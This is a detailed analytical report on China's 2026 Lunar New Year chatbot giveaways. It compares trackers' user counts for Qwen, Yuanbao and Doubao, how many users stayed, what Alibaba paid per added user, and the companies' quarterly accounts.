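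Under that rule, a person with two phones who reinstalls the app on one of them counts as three users in a month, while a couple who share a phone count as one. The referral rewards gave people a reason to put chatbots on relatives' phones and on spare phones, so device counts may have overstated the number of people more in February than in an ordinary month. These documents show that both companies sell tools that can count one person as several users, but not how Alibaba arrived at its 300 million or Tencent at its own totals.

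Someone counted as an active user may also have done very little in the app. QuestMobile estimates that about 54 million people opened Qwen on 7 February without taking part in the promotion. That was almost ten times Qwen's daily audience in January. Many had probably come for a coupon and found the page overloaded, while others may have looked around and left.

If AICPB counted only people who did more than open the app, that could explain part of its lower count for Qwen, but it would not explain its higher count for Yuanbao.

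### How one visit changes a monthly count

Someone who opens an app only once in February adds 1 to its monthly user count but only 1/28 to its average daily count for the month. If 28 million people had each opened Qwen once to order a milk tea, they would have raised its monthly count by 28 million and its average daily count by 1 million.

An app can have 38 million users a day and 203 million a month because most people don't use it every day. Counting each person once for every day they used the app, an average of 38 million a day over 28 days adds up to 1,064 million. Dividing that by 203 million users gives an average of about five days each.

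The calculation mixes QuestMobile's daily average with AICPB's monthly count. AICPB's own figures give a lower result. If Qwen had 10 million users on each of the month's first five days and its peak of 30 million on every day after that, the daily counts would add up to 740 million, or fewer than four days per user. The real number must be lower because the app was not at its peak every day.

Qwen's daily and monthly figures together don't support the conclusion that most of its February users came only once. The ratio of daily to monthly users was about 18 percent in January and 19 percent in February, so the two counts grew at nearly the same rate. Qwen's daily average rose by more than 32 million from January to February. It would have risen by only about 6 million if each of the 172 million additional monthly users had come on a single day.

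If the two trackers' figures can be combined at all, many newcomers must therefore have returned during the month. The chance to use more coupons gave them a good reason to return.

QuestMobile's weekly figures provide a check on the monthly counts that does not depend on AICPB. Qwen had 134 million users in the week of 2 February, then 165 million and 127 million in the next two weeks. A month has at least as many users as its busiest week, so QuestMobile's total for February should be at least 165 million. If nobody had used the app in more than one of those weeks, the three-week total would be 426 million. AICPB's 203 million and Xsignal's 322 million both fall between these two numbers. The lower figure implies much more overlap between the weeks, which seems likely because the app repeatedly offered the same people free drinks.

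Alibaba also said that more than 130 million consumers had made their first purchase with AI through Qwen by 17 February. This figure is consistent with all the monthly counts, though if AICPB's is right, nearly two thirds of the app's users bought something.

### How trackers estimate use

A tracker can estimate how many people use an app by recording activity on a sample of phones, which research firms call a panel, and scaling up the result. iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) is unusually clear about what it measures. It covers apps, websites and individuals' use of AI models through other software, and it draws partly on a panel of computers and mobile devices. The two Reuters reports on AICPB's figures don't explain how the firm produced them.

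The estimates for Qwen differ by too much for chance to explain. China had about 1.28 billion active smartphone users in February, according to Shi and Guo. QuestMobile's figure of 73.5 million is 5.7 percent of them, and AICPB's 30 million is 2.3 percent. In a hypothetical random panel of 100,000 phones, about 5,700 would have opened Qwen on QuestMobile's estimate and 2,300 on AICPB's. Chance would usually change the larger number by less than 150.

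An unrepresentative panel can cause much bigger errors. Suppose half of China's phones are in cities and half in counties, and 4 percent of city phones and 8 percent of county phones open Qwen on a given day. The true total would be about 77 million. A tracker with 90 percent of its panel in cities would estimate 56 million unless it gave the county phones extra weight. This matters for Qwen because nearly half of its early orders came from counties and rural areas. But even a panel this lopsided would explain less than half of the gap between the two trackers.

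AICPB may also mix its own estimates with figures that companies publish. Reuters credits it with a count of nearly 200 million Qwen orders, but Alibaba announced the same number, and an outsider would find it very hard to measure. AICPB's peak of 50 million daily users for Yuanbao is close to the figure from Tencent, which said the app had passed 50 million. If AICPB took its number from Tencent, the match does not confirm Tencent's figure.

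Alibaba's sales offer some support for QuestMobile's higher count of Qwen users. Qwen took roughly 20 million orders a day in the first six days, even though the system was often overloaded. If the app never had more than 30 million daily users, that is at least two orders for every three users. Buyers may have used several coupons a day, but the orders are easier to explain if QuestMobile's higher count is right.

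### Who gained the most?

Doubao had the largest audience in February according to AICPB, QuestMobile and MoonFox. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) reports the findings of MoonFox, another Chinese data company. In all the monthly counts, Qwen's users roughly tripled or grew by more. Yuanbao also grew strongly. Its average daily users more than doubled in QuestMobile's data, and Tencent reported 114 million monthly users. Xsignal's figures imply about 130 million for February, so Tencent's claim doesn't look inflated.

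Trackers disagree on whether Qwen or Yuanbao came second, and the order can also depend on the measure. QuestMobile puts Qwen ahead of Yuanbao on both the busiest day and the monthly average. MoonFox puts Yuanbao ahead. AICPB puts Yuanbao ahead on the busiest day but ranks Qwen second among Chinese apps by monthly users, behind Doubao. Both of AICPB's rankings could be right if Qwen had more users over the month but Yuanbao's use was more concentrated on New Year's Eve.

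The trackers disagree most about which chatbot gained the most daily users. Alibaba's Qwen gained the most of the three by QuestMobile's count and the fewest by AICPB's. QuestMobile compared monthly averages and found that Qwen added about 33 million, Doubao 21 million and Yuanbao 10 million. AICPB compared early February with the busiest day and found increases of about 75 million for Doubao, 30 million for Yuanbao and a little over 20 million for Qwen.

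## How many users stayed

In July, Qwen had about two and a half times as many monthly users as in January. Doubao kept growing after the holiday, while Yuanbao lost much of what it had gained. The trackers publish only totals. Totals from a single tracker can show how much of each increase lasted, but outsiders can't tell from them how many of the people who came for a gift were still using the apps. An app whose count stays at 100 million may have kept the same people or replaced half of them.

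### The first weeks

All three apps lost daily users after New Year's Eve, Yuanbao the most and Qwen the least, according to AICPB counts reported by Reuters. Qwen still had 22 million daily users on 21 February, 73 percent of its peak five days earlier. AICPB attributed Qwen's retention to the app's practical, everyday uses, and expected Doubao and Yuanbao to find it harder to keep the users they had attracted with television and cash.

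However, Qwen's users still had coupons to spend, while Doubao's draws had ended on 16 February. According to Wallstreetcn, Morgan Stanley cautioned that Qwen's daily numbers may have held up partly because Alibaba kept extending the coupons, eventually to 3 March. AICPB's choice of peak also made Qwen's fall look smaller. QuestMobile puts the app's busiest day on 7 February, with 73.5 million users, so much of the fall may have come before New Year's Eve.

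The bank found that Doubao settled above its earlier level, but that Yuanbao had given back almost its entire gain by early March.

The bank also looked at how long people spent in each app. Qwen's users averaged 6.3 minutes a day before the campaign, and that average fell as low as 3 minutes during it. Yuanbao's average fell by about 32 percent from January, to 6.5 minutes, and Doubao's fell by 15 percent, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7. The bank concluded that people were using Qwen mainly to redeem coupons and had little interest in the AI itself.

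That is probably right about the newcomers, but an average also falls when many brief visitors join and regular users change nothing. QuestMobile put Qwen's average daily users at 5.7 million in January and 38 million in February. If the original 5.7 million kept spending 6.3 minutes a day and the overall average was 3 minutes, the other 32.3 million spent about 2.4 minutes each, roughly enough time to order a drink. Total time in the app would still have more than tripled, from 36 million to 114 million minutes a day.

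Alibaba wanted ordering through Qwen to be quick, so short visits are also less worrying than they would be for a chatbot used for conversation. Someone who spends two minutes a week buying lunch through Qwen may be worth more to the company than someone who chats for an hour, so the fall in minutes spent is weak evidence about who would come back.

### From spring to summer

Xsignal's monthly counts, which 杜 and 罗 reported in July and updated in August, cover the longest period after the holiday.

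| Chatbot | January | February | March to May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | about 330 million | no figure | about 500 million from March | 528 million | 529 million |
| Qwen app | 72 million | 322 million | 170 to 190 million | about 207 million | 177 million |
| DeepSeek | close to July's level | no figure | highest in April | 165 million | 139 million |
| Yuanbao | no figure | about 130 million | no figure | 79 million | no figure |

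Qwen lost more than 130 million monthly users after the promotion ended, but then its count stopped falling. It had added 250 million users by February, and the equivalent of 135 million of them (54 percent) remained in June and 105 million (42 percent) in July.

Yuanbao's June figure was almost 40 percent below February's. The app lost users in both May and June and dropped below 100 million. This decline looks slower than the one Morgan Stanley described, perhaps because people who stopped opening Yuanbao every day still used it occasionally.

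The July drop in Qwen's users probably had little to do with the coupons. Thirteen of the 20 largest AI apps lost users that month. DeepSeek, which was not one of the four companies in the hongbao war, lost 15.9 percent of its users, slightly more than Qwen's 14.6 percent. ByteDance's study app, Doubao Aixue, lost 40 percent, which suggests that the school holidays were partly responsible for the declines.

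Xsignal also lists a much smaller product under the English name "Qwen", separately from the Chinese-named app that Alibaba promoted with coupons. The headline of 杜 and 罗's August article reported the smaller product's fall to 8.7 million users in July, but that figure doesn't show how many coupon users stayed.

### The picture in September

Yuanbao had 37.33 million monthly users in September, down 25.1 percent in a quarter, according to QuestMobile figures reported by 网易. That implies about 50 million in June. 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) gives QuestMobile's mid-year ranking, and 杨's *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (2026) gives most of its September figures.

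| Chatbot | Monthly users, mid-year | Monthly users, September | Daily average, January | Daily average, February | Daily users, 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 million | 419 million | 74.5 million | 95.8 million | 181 million |
| Qwen app | 167 million | 158 million | 5.7 million | 38 million | 29 million |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | 123 million | no figure | no figure | no figure |
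| Yuanbao | about 50 million | 37.3 million | 7 million | 17.2 million | no figure |

Doubao had 25 percent more users on 30 September than on the night of the Spring Festival Gala. The Gala may have introduced some of these users to the app, but most of Doubao's growth since January came after the giveaway ended.

Qwen's 29 million daily users were five times its January average but about a quarter below its February average. Qwen's and DeepSeek's monthly user counts both fell by about 5 percent between mid-year and September. By then, most people who had wanted only a free drink had probably left, and Qwen was losing users for the same reasons as DeepSeek, which had not handed out coupons.

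On 30 September, Qwen still had 72 percent of its gain in users when measured from February's daily average, but 34 percent when measured from the busiest day. The 34 percent figure compares an ordinary day with one on which millions of people were collecting free tea, so the 72 percent figure is fairer, though it also counts people who joined after the coupons ended.

User retention is hardest to track for Baidu's Ernie. Xsignal placed it between 10 million and 100 million monthly users in June, a range too wide to show whether the campaign had a lasting effect.

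### How often people came back

According to QuestMobile's autumn report, Doubao users opened the chatbot an average of 72 times each in September, compared with about 65 times for DeepSeek, 38.7 for Yuanbao and fewer than 20 for Qwen.

Multiplying these averages by the number of monthly users gives about 30 billion opens for Doubao during the month and at most 3.2 billion for Qwen. Qwen had more than a third as many users as Doubao but at most about a tenth as many opens.

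Yuanbao's remaining users came back about twice as often as Qwen's, although Qwen had kept far more of its February audience. Perhaps Yuanbao's casual users had already left, and those who stayed liked it. Qwen may have kept many occasional users who came back to order something and otherwise used another chatbot. Someone like Li Hao, the delivery driver who told Michigan Public that he still preferred Doubao, could return to Qwen just for another bargain.

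How often people open an app is also a poor measure of how much they shop through it. Someone who orders lunch through Qwen twice a week might open it only nine times a month, but would be the kind of customer Alibaba hoped to win. Counting these customers would require the number of orders placed since the coupons ended, which the trackers' user counts don't include.

Even at Doubao, the average number of uses fell by 6.1 percent and time per person by 7.8 percent between June and September, while both rose for DeepSeek. Newer users may have used the app less, as they did in February. Across China's standalone AI apps, the average fell from 92.7 uses a month in the mid-year figures reported by TechNode (2026) to 88.2 in September.

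### What Alibaba paid per user

Qwen gained 250 million monthly users from January to February, according to Xsignal. If the coupons cost Alibaba their estimated face value of 5 billion yuan, the company paid roughly 20 yuan for each added user. By July, the app had only 105 million more users than in January, which raises the cost to about 48 yuan, or nearly $7, per added user.

| Measure of Qwen's gain since January | Users added | Cost per added user |
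|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in February (Xsignal) | 250 million | 20 yuan |
| Monthly users in June (Xsignal) | 135 million | 37 yuan |
| Monthly users in July (Xsignal) | 105 million | 48 yuan |
| Daily users on 30 September (QuestMobile) | 23.3 million | 215 yuan |

Alibaba's February spending was fixed, so the cost per monthly user rose by 11 yuan from June to July because Qwen had fewer monthly users. Other apps were losing users too. The cost per daily user is much higher because Qwen has far fewer daily users than monthly ones. If the coupons actually cost 3 or 4 billion yuan, the July cost per monthly user falls to between 29 and 38 yuan.

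These prices are probably too low, because they are calculated as if the coupons brought in every user Qwen gained after January. Suppose 60 million of February's newcomers were still using the app in July, and 45 million other people had joined since February for reasons unrelated to the coupons. The total gain would still be 105 million, but Alibaba would have paid 83 yuan for each newcomer it kept. Some of those 60 million would have tried Qwen even without a coupon.

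The coupons may have kept some January users who would otherwise have left, but this method does not count them as a gain. There were probably too few of them to cancel out the other errors, since Qwen was a new app that was already growing quickly.

### Other reasons for the growth

Qwen was already growing quickly before the coupons. NetEase reported that Qwen's monthly users in September 2026 were up 5,076.6 percent from a year earlier, which implies only about 3 million in September 2025. By January 2026, QuestMobile counted 5.7 million daily users on average. Alibaba opened the app to the public in its present form in November 2025, so it would probably have had many more users by the summer even without a giveaway.

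The whole market was also growing. China's standalone AI apps had 546 million monthly users in September, 82.1 percent more than a year earlier. People were getting used to asking chatbots for things they had once looked up in a search engine. QuestMobile found that time spent per person in search apps had dropped 17.2 percent since the previous August. Some of them would have tried Qwen eventually because it was well known and free.

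A new model can also attract many users, though their interest can fade much as it does with coupons. Kimi, a chatbot from the startup Moonshot AI, gained about 16 million monthly users in July, a rise of 62 percent, after the company released its K3 model. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions on 19 July to save computing power for existing subscribers. DeepSeek's user count peaked for the half-year in April, when the company released a preview of its V4 model, but was back to around 160 million in May and June.

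On 3 June Alibaba also began letting other companies run their services inside the Qwen app, and Qwen's monthly users passed 200 million that month. June is a major shopping season, so the new services may not have caused the rise. Alibaba was also adding Qwen to cars, phones and earphones, although it is unclear whether Xsignal's count includes people who used it there.

Publicity does not explain the user totals very well. Beijing News and Xsignal rank AI apps by media attention. Qwen led that ranking every month from April to July, when it had far fewer users than in February. Doubao fell to third in May and June, while its audience reached a new high.

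### The missing comparison group

To know how many users it gained from the coupons, Alibaba would need to know how many of the same people would have used Qwen without them. The usual method is to offer coupons to one random group and withhold them from another, then compare the groups' use of the app months later.

For example, suppose Alibaba gives 1,000 people a 25 yuan coupon each and gives nothing to another 1,000. In September, 300 people in the first group use Qwen and 180 in the second. About 180 of the 300 would probably have used Qwen without a coupon, so the coupons added only about 120 users, at a cost of 208 yuan each. Counting all 300 would put the cost at 83 yuan each. Alibaba may have run such a test, but no results are public.

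The growth of other chatbots is a poor guide to how Qwen would have grown without coupons, because it varied so much. DeepSeek's audience in July was about the same as at the start of the year, according to Xsignal. If Qwen's would also have stayed flat, the campaign added all 105 million extra users. Doubao's audience grew by about 60 percent over the same period. At that rate, Qwen would have had 115 million users in July without the coupons, so the campaign would have added 62 million, at a cost of about 81 yuan each.

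Neither Doubao nor DeepSeek is really comparable to Qwen. Doubao ran its own giveaway, and DeepSeek was already well established in January, when Qwen had been open to the public for less than two months. New apps often grow faster than established ones, so even the comparison with Doubao may overstate the coupons' effect.

Alibaba could use its own records to separate the effect of the coupons from general growth much better than monthly totals can. People who asked for a coupon during the pause around 9 February were probably similar to those who had received one a day or two earlier, so the company could compare how many in each group were still using Qwen in the autumn. The comparison would be imperfect, since some people who missed out at first got a coupon later, and others may have left because they were annoyed with the app.

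### Why Yuanbao declined

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, acknowledged in November that Yuanbao had been less successful than the company expected. Nearly all of the app's extra daily users had left by early March, and its monthly user count fell again from May to September. Considering these two declines separately makes it easier to weigh the explanations in the Chinese press.

Usage fell early because most of Tencent's draws gave visitors little reason to return once the cash ran out. In its December analysis, 网易 argues that the campaign proved Tencent could direct a huge audience to an app, but not that the app was good enough to keep it. 钛媒体's *元宝退？WorkBuddy进* adds that WeChat keeps its users because their friends and old conversations are there, while someone who leaves Yuanbao gives up much less.

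网易 attributes much of the later decline to Yuanbao's position inside Tencent. The app began in the company's engineering division in May 2024 and moved to its cloud division around the 2025 holiday. Tencent wanted it both to be a popular consumer app and to bring business to its cloud services. It depended on WeChat for visitors, but a separate division ran WeChat. These conflicts could have slowed the app's development, but they don't explain why the decline happened when it did, since Yuanbao had the same divided purpose while it was growing.

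A fall in promotion fits the timing better. Tencent's total marketing spending rose 44 percent year on year in the first quarter, 26 percent in the second and only 6 percent in the third, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026). Yuanbao may have lost users because Tencent advertised it less, or Tencent may have cut back because users were already leaving. The figures cover the whole company, including its office assistant, WorkBuddy, so they don't show whether Yuanbao's advertising fell before its users left.

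Yuanbao also faced competition from Tencent's other assistants. By October, WorkBuddy was using more tokens than Yuanbao, according to 财新's *腾讯为AI智能体打通多款产品 WorkBuddy的Token消耗超越元宝* (2026). Token use is a poor guide to the number of users, because a single office task can involve far more text than a question to a chatbot. Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat, was a more direct competitor. Tencent reported that 30 million people a day were using it by November, although it was still in limited testing. Because they could get help without opening a separate app, Xiaowei may have drawn some users away from Yuanbao in the summer and autumn. It can't explain the collapse in Yuanbao's daily use by early March if it was not yet widely available.

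钛媒体 also reports that Yuanbao's monthly users were still growing in the third quarter. This contradicts the 25.1 percent fall that QuestMobile reported, unless Tencent also counts people who use Yuanbao inside its other products. 钛媒体 notes that Tencent has not published Yuanbao's retention rate or the cost of attracting each user, so outsiders can't check whether the newcomers left or used it less.

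Tencent is still developing the app. It recently added an AI search service that other businesses can also use, TechNode reported in November.

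## Whether the money was well spent

If Alibaba's coupons cost it their full face value, it paid about 48 yuan for each extra monthly user that Qwen still had in July. The money was well spent if these users earn the company more than 48 yuan each. Because the chatbot is free, that income has to come from what people buy through it, from advertising or from features they later pay for.

Even when a product is free, people have to install it, connect their accounts and change how they usually do things. A coupon can make up for that effort once, and the coupon pays off if they then come back without one. But chatbots are expensive to run. 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, points out that computing costs rise as people use a chatbot more often and for harder tasks. A company that wins a heavy user therefore has to keep paying for that person's computing after the coupon is used.

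Companies may also pay because their competitors might. Suppose two chatbots compete for 100 million new users, each worth 40 yuan over time. If neither pays for users, they split them and gain 2 billion yuan each. If only one spends 1 billion on coupons and wins 80 million users, it gains 2.2 billion after costs and the other gains 0.8 billion. If both spend 1 billion, they split the users and gain only 1 billion each. Each company does better by paying, whatever the other does, although both would gain more if neither paid than if both did.

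The result changes if people leave so soon that each newcomer is worth only 20 yuan. A company that runs a giveaway when its competitor doesn't would then make 0.6 billion yuan, less than the 1 billion it would have made if neither had run one. The case for the giveaways therefore depends on how long people stay and how much the company earns from them in that time.

### Does a first use start a habit?

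According to Dao Insights, Tencent's giveaway aimed to form habits as well as win downloads. KrASIA makes a similar point about Alibaba, which paid people to let an AI handle a purchase, not just to chat with it. *China's AI freebies are a show of fear and greed*, a Reuters commentary that Oman Observer carried in February 2026, objected that one-off subsidies do little to build loyalty.

Yuanbao's daily use had collapsed by early March, which supports the objection. Qwen kept more of its new users, but many of them seem to open it only occasionally.

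According to 饶 and the brokerage Longport, Alibaba's managers said in August that 250 million people had tried shopping with AI through Qwen since the app's launch. The company had counted 130 million first purchases by 17 February, so many people first tried it later, some of them presumably without a coupon. But the total is cumulative, so it can only rise, and it includes everyone who ordered one free tea and never returned. Xsignal counted 177 million monthly users in July. If the two figures are comparable, at least 73 million of the people who had tried AI shopping did not open Qwen that month.

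### Will people start their shopping in a chatbot?

The second claim is that people will start their purchases in whichever assistant they use most. The American retailer Walmart has tested part of this idea. In October 2025 it announced that shoppers would be able to buy its products inside ChatGPT without visiting its site. According to KrASIA, Walmart executive Daniel Danker later told Wired that the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who buy) for products sold this way was a third of the rate for products that required a click to Walmart's site.

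Danker also said that ChatGPT brought in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines. Chatbots may therefore work better for discovering products than for paying for them. KrASIA suggests that shoppers often want to compare products, put together a basket or decide later.

Those problems matter less for a cup of tea than for a week's groceries. Alibaba also owns both Qwen and the shopping site Taobao, so it can earn money even if someone asks Qwen for advice and then buys on Taobao. But Alibaba says it put a Qwen shopping assistant inside the Taobao app in May. People who start their shopping there can now get AI help without the Qwen app, so Alibaba has less reason to pay them to install it.

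At the end of September, Doubao had about six times as many daily users as Qwen. If people do start shopping in their main assistant, most of them will therefore start with a competitor of Alibaba. That prospect gave Alibaba a reason to spend heavily in February, but the coupons did not make Qwen most people's main assistant.

### How many orders would repay the coupons?

KrASIA considers a commission or service fee on purchases a plausible way for Qwen to make money eventually. To illustrate how many orders this would take, this example assumes that Alibaba earns a 3 percent commission, the average order is 30 yuan, nobody uses a coupon, handling orders costs nothing, and Alibaba would not otherwise have received any of them. None of these assumptions comes from Alibaba.

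Each order then earns 0.90 yuan, so it takes 54 orders to repay the 48 yuan. That would take about a year for someone who orders once a week and four and a half years for someone who orders once a month.

| Change to the example | Earned per order | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 yuan | 54 |
| The coupons cost 4 billion yuan, or 38 yuan per user | 0.90 yuan | 43 |
| Alibaba paid 83 yuan for each newcomer it kept | 0.90 yuan | 93 |
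| Half of the orders would have come through Taobao anyway | 0.45 yuan | 107 |
| The average order is 60 yuan | 1.80 yuan | 27 |
| Users buy air tickets for 700 yuan | 21 yuan | 3 |

Whether Alibaba recovers its money depends mostly on what people buy. It would earn as much from three air tickets as from a year of weekly tea orders, so the travel bookings that Fliggy reported over the holiday may matter more than one would expect from their small number. At 30 yuan per order, Alibaba would need about 5.6 billion orders to recover 5 billion yuan, 28 times as many as users placed during the holiday promotion.

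The weakest assumption is probably that every order is new. Most people who ordered tea through Qwen could have ordered it through Taobao, and Alibaba would have earned the same commission. A chatbot that suggests two or three shops also has less room for paid listings than a page of search results. Alibaba's income from sellers' advertising and marketing services, which it calls customer management revenue, grew 8 percent on a comparable basis in the March quarter but only 1 percent in the September quarter. The slowdown has many possible causes, but Qwen has not visibly increased this income.

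Running costs would increase the number of orders Alibaba needs to recover its money. In the September quarter, the Alibaba unit that contains the Qwen app, the model laboratories and the office product lost 10.5 billion yuan. If a tenth of that loss came from answering Qwen's 158 million monthly users, the cost would be about 27 yuan per user a year, equal to the commission on 30 orders. A person who ordered every week would then bring in about 20 yuan a year after costs, and Alibaba would need more than two years to recover its 48 yuan.

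Some orders placed through Qwen may also lose Alibaba money, because its fast-delivery business is still unprofitable. 凤凰网's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026) puts that business's loss at around 10 billion yuan a quarter, down from 30 billion or more a year earlier. Alibaba expects it to become profitable only in the financial year ending in March 2029.

### Is the first company hard to dislodge?

Doubao's lead gives some support to Tencent's worry that people would get used to a competitor's assistant. *China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026) found that Doubao had roughly twice as many monthly users as the second-largest app in March, even after its competitors' giveaways.

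But being first did not keep Baidu ahead, and Qwen's growth shows that a newcomer could still gain tens of millions of users within weeks. DeepSeek kept a stable audience while taking little part in the big promotions, as Zhu points out, so a company could keep its users without joining the giveaways.

The defensive argument also has a problem whether or not people change chatbots easily. If they do, Tencent and Alibaba could have waited and competed later with better products. If they don't, a few weeks of gifts were unlikely to win many regular users from Doubao. Paying early makes most sense to attract people who have not yet chosen a chatbot. Many people were in that position in January, when hundreds of millions of internet users had not recently used generative AI.

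### The comparison with WeChat Pay

Sun (2026) argues in *Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red‑packet Giveaway Can’t Buy an AI* that Yuanbao's giveaway had little in common with the red envelopes that helped make WeChat Pay popular. People who joined WeChat Pay verified their identity and linked a bank card, and then their friends gave them a reason to stay.

A payment service becomes more useful as more people join. If four members of a family send one another money through WeChat, the fifth needs WeChat to take part. But a chatbot gives the fifth person the same answer whichever app the others use, and that person can try the same question in another free chatbot seconds later.

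Yuanbao's group chats were meant to give people a social reason to stay, but their friends were already on WeChat. Qwen came closer to the earlier model because its coupons left people with linked Taobao and Alipay accounts. Yet people who delete Qwen can still use those accounts in the original apps, so they lose little by leaving.

Sun predicted that people would leave for the most capable model when the envelopes ran out, and compared Yuanbao to Internet Explorer, which came with Windows but still lost to Google's faster Chrome. The prediction fits Yuanbao's early losses, but model quality does not explain everything, since DeepSeek's audience rose with a new model in April and soon fell back. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, says ByteDance is strong in product design and consumer experience, which can keep people using an app even when a competitor has a better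 model.

Baidu's giveaway at the 2019 Spring Festival Gala may be a closer comparison than WeChat's, because it promoted a search app that, like a chatbot, worked just as well whether or not people's friends used it. But RADII's article came out too soon afterwards to show how many people kept using the app. Dao Insights reports that critics found Baidu's earlier red envelope campaigns expensive and clumsy. Without a retention figure, that criticism is weak evidence about how long people attracted by a giveaway stay.

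### What the companies' accounts show

None of the three listed companies reports the cost of its holiday giveaway separately. Their January to March results, which cover the whole holiday period, can still show whether the estimates are large relative to their other spending.

| Company | Marketing costs, March quarter 2025 | Marketing costs, March quarter 2026 | Estimated giveaway | Giveaway compared with 2026 marketing costs |
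|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 36.2 billion yuan | 53.4 billion yuan | 5 billion yuan | 9 percent |
| Tencent | 7.9 billion yuan | 11.3 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan | 9 percent |
| Baidu (includes administration) | about 5.9 billion yuan | 4.9 billion yuan | 0.5 billion yuan | 10 percent |

The giveaways were about equally large for the three companies by this measure, although Alibaba gave away ten times as much as Baidu.

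Alibaba (2026) attributed the 17.2 billion yuan increase in its marketing costs mainly to fast delivery and to winning users for the Qwen app. Even 5 billion yuan in coupons would explain less than a third of the increase. The coupons' share may be smaller still, because Alibaba subtracts some delivery subsidies from its revenue instead of counting them as marketing.

The effect on profit is easier to see. Alibaba's adjusted profit, which leaves out interest, tax and some other items, fell 84 percent, from 32.6 billion yuan to 5.1 billion. The coupons could account for about 18 percent of that fall. By the stricter measure of operating profit, Alibaba lost 848 million yuan. Even if the coupons cost only 3 billion yuan, it would have made an operating profit without them, assuming nothing else changed.

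For the March quarter, Alibaba reported Qwen's consumer business as part of a group called "All others", which also included logistics, maps and groceries and lost 21.2 billion yuan. From the June quarter, it moved the Qwen app into a new unit with its model laboratories and office product. The new unit lost 13.9 billion yuan that quarter, compared with 3.2 billion a year earlier, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba’s cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill*. The March and June losses don't show whether Qwen's results improved, because the two groups contained different businesses.

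In the September quarter, the new unit's revenue rose 51 percent to 4.4 billion yuan and its loss narrowed to 10.5 billion, still three times as large as a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the increase from a year earlier partly to the app's rising computing costs. The coupons had expired six months before, so these were the continuing costs of serving users and developing AI.

Alibaba as a whole recovered. Its adjusted profit for the quarter rose 260 percent to 32.6 billion yuan, mainly because heavy spending on the food delivery war had reduced profit a year earlier. The company could afford the coupons, since their full face value was about a tenth of the 50.5 billion yuan it put into long-term assets, mostly computing equipment, in the September quarter.

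The giveaway is hard to find in Tencent's accounts. Marketing costs rose from a year earlier, mainly because of AI apps and new games, according to Longport, but were lower than the 13 billion yuan spent in the previous quarter, before the giveaway. In *Significant Progress in Hy Capabilities and Productivity AI Agents*, Tencent reported an adjusted operating profit of 75.6 billion yuan, which would have been 84.4 billion without its new AI products. The giveaway could account for at most about 1 billion of that 8.8 billion difference. The rest went on developing, running and promoting Yuanbao and Tencent's other AI products.

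Baidu reported that its selling and administrative costs fell 34 percent from the previous quarter. The main reasons were lower staff costs and smaller provisions for customers who might not pay, and these savings may have hidden the cost of the envelopes. If Baidu spent its full budget, the envelopes cost about 4 percent of its gross profit of 12.5 billion yuan.

Baidu's Ernie Assistant had nearly twice as many daily users in March as a year earlier, and more than three times as many conversation rounds, according to MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Much of that growth may have come before the campaign. The brokerage Webull reports that the search app containing Ernie had 655 million monthly users in March, down from 679 million in December. The envelopes may have led more of Baidu's users to try AI, but they did not increase its overall audience.

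ByteDance is privately owned and does not publish comparable accounts. Gordon notes that the company faces less pressure from shareholders to show a profit, so it could more easily spend on prizes that might take years to pay off.

### From free drinks to paid features

Alibaba's priorities changed quickly. In March it combined five AI units into the Alibaba Token Hub, led by its chief executive, Eddie Wu. In a letter about the change, Wu described the aim as creating, delivering and using tokens. According to 凤凰网, the company shifted during 2026 from winning Qwen users to selling tokens, then to office products and other uses with better commercial prospects, and by autumn to designing its own chips.

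One way to make money from the chatbots was to sell subscriptions to consumers, but a Tencent executive had warned in 2025 that this was very hard to do in China, according to Oman Observer. By May, Zhu reported, computing costs were pushing the largest apps towards charging anyway, and ByteDance was reportedly preparing paid versions of Doubao. In August, Qwen introduced paid subscriptions for professional and productivity features.

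Subscriptions could repay the coupons faster than tea orders, but only if enough people buy them. If a subscription costs 20 yuan a month and there are no running costs, one subscriber repays 48 yuan within three months. If only one user in 20 subscribes, each subscriber has to cover 960 yuan for 20 users, which takes four years.

Businesses can pay much more. The main business version of WorkBuddy, Tencent's office assistant, costs 198 yuan a month per employee, according to 钛媒体's *2027年，AI办公广告战才真正打响* (2026). On the earlier assumptions, Alibaba would need 220 tea orders to earn that much in commission. Employers may also find the price easier to justify, because an office assistant can search company documents, summarise meetings and prepare presentations.

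Tencent said WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users by early November, while ByteDance's Doubao Work had passed 8 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. Alibaba's office product led in monthly users in October, with 46.7 million, compared with 36.7 million for WorkBuddy and 19.3 million for Doubao Work, according to QuestMobile figures reported in 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026).

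Tencent says WorkBuddy earns more than $500 million (about 3.3 billion yuan) a year, over three times its holiday budget, but it calculated this by assuming that seven days of sales would continue all year. 钛媒体 says Tencent chose the seven days with the highest sales, while Yicai Global describes them as the latest seven. ByteDance reported more than 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from Doubao Work within three months of launch, though many of those customers were already paying for Lark, ByteDance's workplace software.

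### The advertising planned for 2027

The companies are preparing to spend on promotion again. 钛媒体 reports that Alibaba plans to spend about 400 million yuan advertising Qwen's office product in the first half of 2027, and that ByteDance has set aside a similar sum for Doubao Work. With Tencent's spending on WorkBuddy, the total exceeds 1 billion yuan, about an eighth of the estimated cost of the New Year giveaways. The new spending is spread over six months and aimed at people whose employers might pay for the products.

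Sales staff described a slower market to 钛媒体. One Tencent Cloud salesperson had sold between 100 and 200 WorkBuddy seats in eight months. Another, at ByteDance's cloud business, had sold no Doubao Work contracts since the product launched in August. Most of the customers Alibaba's sales staff had approached were still trying its product. These are a few people's experiences, but they suggest that high user counts include many people whose employers pay nothing.

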